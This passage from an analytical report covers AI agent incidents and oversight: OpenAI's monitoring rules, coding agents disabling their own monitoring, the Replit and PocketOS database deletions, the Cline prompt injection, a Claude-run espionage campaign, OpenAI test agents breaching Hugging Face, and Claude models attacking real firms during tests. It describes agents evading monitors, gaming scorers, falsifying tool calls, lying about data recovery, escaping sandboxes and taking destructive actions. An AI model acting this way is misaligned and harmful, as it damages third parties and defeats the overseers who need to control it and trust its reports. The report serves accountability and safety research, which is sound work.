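The monitor also relies on users to judge whether a pause was justified, even though they want the task finished. Users who see many unnecessary pauses may start dismissing them, as they do with permission prompts. OpenAI has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often and aims to do so without weakening the safeguards, but it has not published figures on how often the monitor interrupts or how effective the safeguards remain.

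### Rules adopted after July 2026

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the long-running model, but not the tests that led to the breach. The August rules described earlier were meant to close that gap.

Under the rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of receiving signs of concerning activity. Staff have a separate 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams.

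The rule on pausing puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Without it, responders might let a valuable training run go on until they were certain that something was wrong. But even if everyone meets the limits, an agent could keep working for an hour and take hundreds of actions. In the September case described earlier, the monitor worked quickly, and the delay came afterwards.

OpenAI is also clarifying who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. One of its teams had noticed early signs of trouble in May, but the people who handled the first security response in July did not know how significant those signs were. The company eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down without waiting for a person. That would remove the slowest step, but each false alarm would end legitimate work, so the monitors would need a low false-alarm rate.

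In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened their own monitoring during ordinary engineering work. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither case received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and that neither run stopped automatically. In several other cases, an agent had started new workloads with monitoring switched off. The company could see what the original agent did but not what it had launched, so a coverage figure based on the original agents would miss these workloads.

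OpenAI updated Auto-review, which all its internal Codex agents must use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring mattered or had a tendency to avoid it. Better instructions might solve the first problem but probably not the second.

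Anthropic's main addition was a live classifier for test environments. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can therefore prevent harm that OpenAI's 30-minute procedure could only cut short. Blocking is easier in a sealed test than in everyday work, where an agent may have many legitimate reasons to use the internet.

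Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. Some high-risk environments were still paused at the end of August. Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running an agent with weaker protection.

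### Monitoring customers' agents

Much less is known about how developers monitor their customers' agents. Anthropic's released models have live classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. These classifiers are designed to stop misuse, so they may not catch an agent that deletes the wrong database for an honest customer. OpenAI does look for misbehaviour by the model when it monitors Astra's customers, but its published coverage and escalation figures are for internal agents.

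*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares what leading developers publish about monitoring after release. Common practices include channels for users to report problems, anonymous escalation for employees and, at some companies, rewards for people who find faults. These help, but only if someone notices that something has gone wrong. OpenAI has also tried to find failures nobody thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose such failures from how users respond. This method can find many failures that annoy users, but it probably misses those that users never see.

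Privacy limits how closely a developer can monitor the agents its customers use. Inside its own company, a developer can record everything an agent does and have staff read it, but a customer's logs may contain medical records, trade secrets or other people's messages. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. The records of that work are spread across several companies that do not share them, so no single company can follow the whole task. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agent logs, with rules from the start on what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it.

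Cost also limits monitoring. The bank would have to pay to store and process every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. Live checks add to that cost. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, needs about 20% extra computing power.

Monitoring can take much less computation than that. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its live misuse classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving heavier analysis for what that check flags. With so little overhead, a developer could check every customer. But anything the light check misses never reaches the heavier analysis, which is the same weakness as in the arithmetic above.

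The number of alerts may be the hardest limit to overcome. A developer that monitored ten million customer sessions a day with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would have about 10,000 false alarms a day to review. People at Anthropic review 50 transcripts a week. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of analysts experience burnout, and note that analysts routinely miss important signals among the false alarms. Reviewers also need to know the customer's business. When an agent at the bank rejects a client, the reviewer has to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

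Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to risk and record less. They point to network security, where firms may log only one in every thousand packets of data. Sampling works well for finding frequent problems, but a one-in-a-thousand sample would miss a single disastrous action 99.9% of the time. High-risk agents therefore need full monitoring, and the customer can often tell better than the developer which agents are high-risk.

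Customers can buy monitoring tools, but there is little evidence of how well they work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found that most of the sources on generative AI claimed real-world use without evaluating it. One vendor cites more than 4,000 teams as users and another more than 10 billion monitored model outputs. Those figures measure sales and volume, but a customer choosing a tool would need to know its miss and false-alarm rates.

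## Harm done by agents in customers' hands

Agents run by customers have deleted live databases, helped an attacker tamper with a software company's releases and carried out most of a state-sponsored espionage campaign. In each case, a company involved has published an account or statement, so outsiders can see what the agent could access, who gave it that access and which safeguard failed.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

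Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

Replit's product let an agent doing development work write to the live database, and the freeze did not remove that access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, rather than a limit on what it can do.

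Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The agent then falsely told him that Replit's restore function would not work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

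### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented case of 2026 happened on April 24. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, was using Cursor, another firm's coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's Abdelwahab described it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

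The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single delete command. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, along with every backup from the previous three months that PocketOS could see.

Nobody had meant to give the agent this access. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried full authority over the PocketOS account. He accused Railway of offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed, but acknowledged that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the loss partly on PocketOS's decision to let an agent into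 its live system, but "decision" is too strong a word, since by Crane's account he did not know what the token could do.

Several safeguards failed. The agent broke its written rules against destructive actions that the user had not requested. Nothing stopped it from reading the file that held the token. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but stopping the deletion would have required a reaction within seconds.

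PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data. It now delays API deletions by 48 hours too, delays the deletion of backups, and is reviewing how it presents token permissions. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes any change by Cursor or Anthropic.

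When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane called this a confession, but a model's explanation after the fact is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the action. The commands the agent ran are better evidence. The agent was overeager in using the token, and it probably also made an honest mistake about what the volume contained when it deleted live data.

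More recent reports are less well documented. In October 2026, for example, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described the loss of hundreds of days of production work.

### Prompt injection at Cline

Cline makes its own coding agent, but it was also a customer when it used an agent based on Claude Code to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline had allowed this agent to run commands and edit files, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report. A stranger could therefore plant instructions for the agent in a report.

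The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and warned Cline privately. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline of the case, dates his last unanswered email to February 7, 2026. He published his findings two days later, and Cline removed the faulty setup about 30 minutes after that. But Cline did not cancel the publishing token the setup had exposed, according to *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* (2026). On February 17 someone used the token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed an unrelated open-source agent called OpenClaw on users' computers.

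Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours before the company replaced it and cancelled the token. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The direct harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release contained no malicious code, but an attacker could have used the same token to send those people malware. Cline was also exposed for longer than eight hours, since the timeline lists an attacker's test activity as early as January 31.

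Cline has since added a more secure way of publishing releases. The agent's vulnerability to planted text made the attack possible, but Cline could have prevented the release by answering Khan or cancelling one token. Such attacks are likely to become more common. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing prompt-injection tools aimed at agents.

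### The espionage campaign with Claude Code

Most of the safeguards that protect a customer fail against deliberate misuse, because the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

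The attackers supplied the access themselves. They connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and built software that split each intrusion into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Human approval did not prevent harm here because the attackers were the ones giving it. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

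Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. Its account does not give a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. Anthropic noticed the attackers because of their sustained activity, but only after they had broken in. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. All of this information comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did through Claude.

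Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities, and said its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to give defenders capable models, but a weaker one for giving every account the same abilities. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later restricted their most capable cyber models to selected users.

The group behind this campaign was well funded and professional, but later attackers needed less skill. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner had breached 14 companies. By September, a single operator using AI agents had compromised 27 organisations and stolen more than 600,000 credit card records, according to *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Townsend (2026) reported in *First Agentic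 AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an agent had allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data.

### What incident counts can show

These cases do not show how often agents cause harm. Calculating a rate would require the number of harmful sessions and the total number of sessions, and there is no reliable public count of either. A hundred deletions would be a rate of 1 in 10,000 if there were a million sessions, but 1 in 10 million if there were a billion. Anthropic's figures on flagged Claude Code sessions, described earlier, include neither number.

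The three main incident databases rely on news reports, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) explains, so they miss failures that a company fixes quietly. They also miss many of each other's cases. Wang and colleagues took 36 entries with "agent" in the title from two databases and found that only six incidents appeared in both. They then checked 280 entries that their search had passed over, and 23 were relevant. At that rate, the two databases would contain more than 200 further cases that the study missed.

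Incident totals depend heavily on definitions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, including 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker. Cyera and the employer of Kumar and colleagues both sell security products for agents, so both benefit from alarming numbers. Kumar and colleagues disclose this, however, and warn against treating their counts as failure rates.

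Comparisons within a database can mislead too. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for agents that ask for approval. Much of this gap comes from how the cases became public, so it is not strong evidence for approval prompts. Of the 25 records on approval-seeking agents, 23 are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, usually before anyone was hurt, while more than half of the records on autonomous agents are real attacks or accidents.

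Individual entries can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly generated by AI, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

The databases are more useful for showing how agents fail. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 safety tests, and found that every test involved instructions planted by an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no one is attacking it. But the registry can rarely show which safeguard failed, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't report what happened to the safeguards.

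### Who is responsible

Several firms can share responsibility for an agent's actions. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the product, PocketOS deployed it and Railway carried out the deletion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the EU AI Act's terms "deployer" for the customer and "provider" for the firm that sells the system under its own name. The study adds a third term, "upstream provider", for the firm that supplied the part that failed. The firms in the PocketOS case could argue over whether that part was the model or Railway's API.

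The case against Anthropic, the model's developer, is that it knew agents could behave this way and is best placed to train the tendency out of the model, which would protect customers of every product built on it. Its internal log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Anthropic had also described overeager behaviour in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. It designed an automated reviewer to block such searches, but the reviewer is part of Claude Code and doesn't protect people who use Claude through Cursor.

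*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a developer's design hides an agent's helpers from the user, the user's failure to step in is a foreseeable result of that design, so it should not relieve the developer of liability. Legal scholars cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) expect developers who have to pay for harm to design safer products.

A developer cannot see which access tokens a customer has left in a file or whether the customer's backups work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how a company has set it up, which is a reason to hold the company that builds the product responsible. That company can impose limits that work whatever the model does. Replit announced separate development and production databases within days of its incident, and nothing suggests that it could not have done so earlier.

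Product builders also advertise safety. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from destroying live systems. A customer who relies on such a promise can reasonably expect the firm to bear some of the loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive supports this expectation, since it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, and that nobody in the chain sees the whole system.

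Customers know best how much damage a mistake would do to them, and they hold the passwords. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off and checks every action himself when Claude works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site. A firm that removes checks to gain speed should not make others bear the losses when something fails. This argument applies strongly to Cline, which left a known weakness open. It applies less to PocketOS, which misunderstood its token, and not to the rental companies, which had no say in how PocketOS used agents.

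It is fairest to hold each party responsible for the safeguards it could most easily have supplied. By that standard, Replit bears most of the blame for the deletion its agent carried out, and Cline for its compromised release. In the PocketOS case, Railway and Cursor bear the largest shares, Railway because its delete command was instant and irreversible, and Cursor because it relied on written rules. PocketOS bears a smaller share for the stored token, and Anthropic bears one for a tendency in its model that it knew about. The attackers are to blame for the espionage campaign, but only Anthropic could have stopped it early, because it had trained the model and built the product, and could see all the tasks together.

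Courts may divide responsibility differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle such cases, partly because victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical cases, including one about lost data. About 36% put part of the blame on the AI system. After learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they had to reassign that blame. They shifted some of it to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these judgements, depending on the method of calculation.

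Such a shift can be expensive for victims. Under the American legal rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full compensation from any one of the parties that deployed or used the AI carelessly. The model's developer and the company that deploys it would divide the cost between them by contract.

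*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use an agent's logs to find the point where it left its authorised task. If the agent strayed on its own, as at PocketOS, Yao would draw on the rules for employees who stray from their duties and on strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable even if it was not careless. But a victim might first have to get those logs from the firms it is suing.

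## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although no customer or attacker had told them to. Agents had been contacting one another and getting onto the internet without permission since May, and OpenAI had restarted its tests after an incomplete clean-up. In an August 26 technical report, OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

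### What the test was for

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a program with a specified flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI uses the results to choose safeguards before it releases a model.

OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers, which would have blocked many of the attempts. The agents also ran without chain-of-thought monitoring or the system prompts and automated reviewer that OpenAI provides for customers. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through a package server on OpenAI's internal network, and that server could reach the internet.

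Of the two models that took part, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and collaborate with other agents. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

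### From a missing file to a break-in

On May 12, an agent could not finish a training task without a protein database file that it had no way to download, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another.

By May 26, agents had also reached the internet through the server. On the same day, other agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create pages on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, but agents were using strangers' accounts more than six weeks before it.

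On June 26, agents running ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. Their heavy use crashed it on July 4. OpenAI investigated the next day, found the compromise and took the server offline. It blocked the flaw the agents had used, revoked their shared credentials and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI's repair to the server lasted about a day. Agents regained internet access early on July 8 and had a new message board by that evening. OpenAI had not changed the model, which had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available, so its agents may have learned to look for both.

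METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. The next day, agents used their new access to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then run their own commands there.

About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud and messaging services. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

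Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual use of credentials on its research systems. Investigators followed up and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that the intruder had taken the same credentials, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

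Agents triggered the alert by breaking into OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. They gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. One of the models active that day came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently. If the agents had stopped after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from the victim, whose investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server in their own records.

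### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that may be impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

The reward hacking began in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and earned a high reward. Rewarding an exploit like this makes similar exploits more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings in this way during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

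The clearest evidence is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, agents cannot complete the attack through the specified flaw. (The estimate can be higher than 22% because an agent may get the right flag by another route.) The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason the longest were the most likely to join the board. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

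The unauthorised communication probably resulted from legitimate training. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, and believes they learned to improvise when the tool was missing. The overall rate of improvised communication stayed roughly flat during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Once the agents could message one another, they often treated the messages as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. A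 few refused. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, including one that wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In July, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's August account agrees that most agents already had the right flag. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw.

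An AI model classified the main motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels closely, but if they are right, keeping the answers secret would not have prevented the attack.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it on the first night, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

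OpenAI called the breach "an outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of events, but the individual events were not rare. By OpenAI's own evidence, complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication were both increasing during training, and flawed tasks are hard to avoid in training runs of that size. A different test could plausibly have combined these problems too.

The evidence on training is also only a correlation. OpenAI showed that the behaviours became more common during a run, but not which parts of the training produced them. To find out, METR has proposed removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes.

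### Warnings before the breach

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents kept using the server for another week, until it crashed.

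By July 5, two groups of staff had seen the message board. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Their response dealt with a compromised server but not with the more serious problem, that agents were cooperating to get out of their tests. The tests resumed two days later.

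OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. This is plausible, since a researcher might see an agent's notes as a curiosity of training, while a security engineer might expect a hacking test to set off hacking alerts. But it does not excuse the decision in June. The responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, which was enough to justify stopping the test. They needed a rule that a test ends when an agent leaves its boundaries, and a better detector would not have helped them.

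OpenAI's two accounts of August 26 differ slightly on this point. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post says they "should have". The blog post is closer to the truth, since staff had an accurate warning two weeks before the breach and chose to continue. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the board in May reported it, or to whom, so outsiders cannot tell whether nobody raised the problem or somebody ignored it. The company is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

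Shutting the agents down also took time. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs shortly after it investigated the July 19 alert, and blocked the test entirely on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down all known work involving the internal model's family, but it then found another version, which it shut down on July 29. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests across the company.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

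After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products than with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. The technical report gives similar results for the ChatGPT and Codex harnesses, but calls the Codex experiments preliminary. OpenAI did not publish the baseline rate or the number of runs.

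Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough by itself. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the attack had shrunk in proportion, about 7 of the 700 attackers would have remained, and single agents made several of the decisive discoveries. But so few agents might never have built a working message board, so the reduction could have helped more than this calculation suggests.

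The result also weakens OpenAI's reason for running the tests without safeguards. Classifiers that block hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking, but an agent can still attack its assigned target when a system prompt tells it to stay within the test and a monitor reads its reasoning. OpenAI could probably have kept the prompt and the monitor, though they might have made the measurement less accurate. It now requires monitoring for such tests.

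OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. This is encouraging, but flagging a recorded action is easier than controlling a live agent. These agents were unusually persistent, and if the reviewer had blocked an action, they might have looked for another that it would not recognise as dangerous.

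OpenAI estimates that its August chain-of-thought monitors, which it had improved with hindsight, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In June, staff received a correct alert and let the test run. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after a severe alert is therefore at least as important as the improved monitors.

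### What the outside investigators found

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI first provided a selection of transcripts that turned out to cover only about 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators asked for more and eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning and covered the great majority of the activity.

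They found that some agents had hurt their own chances of passing to help others. For example, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for risky experiments that might reveal something about the scorer, and some crashed as a result. OpenAI's early description of the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test does not fit these agents well. A developer that assumes each agent will pursue only its own task could overlook this kind of cooperation.

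No agent alerted a person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. An agent could appear to run one command while running another, or show output that the command had not produced. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. If they read the same record, a more skilful version of this technique could hide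 dangerous actions from them.

The investigation has two important limits. The first is that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, because they could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading answers.

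The investigation was also limited by its scope, which METR and OpenAI agreed on. The investigators studied the agents' behavior, almost all of it between July 7 and July 13. They did not examine the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. Their work strongly supports the account of what the agents did, but OpenAI's explanation of its own failures and its retrospective tests still rest on the company's word.

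OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It admits weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a blunter personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

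### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI came under pressure to publish more as soon as it disclosed its role. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Other executives wanted a fuller explanation of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a public technical report and published it five weeks after the disclosure.

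Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out several omissions from the technical report. It does not include the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. It has no code, whereas Hugging Face's report, published a month earlier, does. It also lacks the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August.

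The missing messages matter least, because OpenAI's blog post quotes several. OpenAI also has a reasonable case for withholding code that could help attackers, although Hugging Face judged that it could publish some. The missing prompt is the most serious of the three omissions, since OpenAI's experiments suggest that the prompt and harness together can change an agent's behaviour a hundredfold. METR reports that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. OpenAI therefore did not ask for the attack, but without the full prompt, nobody outside the company can tell how clearly it told the agents to stay inside the test.

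Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week the technical report came out, and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show investigators why staff let the test continue in June.

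## Unauthorised access by Claude, Gemini and Meta models in tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. Within three days it found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google later confirmed that models under test had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders. OpenAI's agents had escaped through a flaw in a server, but these models didn't need to escape because their test environments already had open internet access.

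### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic eventually found four incidents. All occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing company, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and none specified which systems the models could attack. The models did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without cyber classifiers.

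- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It then took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information, and it stopped only when its computing budget ran out.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with almost the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, it found the real company's website and attacked that instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
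- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it within an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the company's live database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.

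### The two searches

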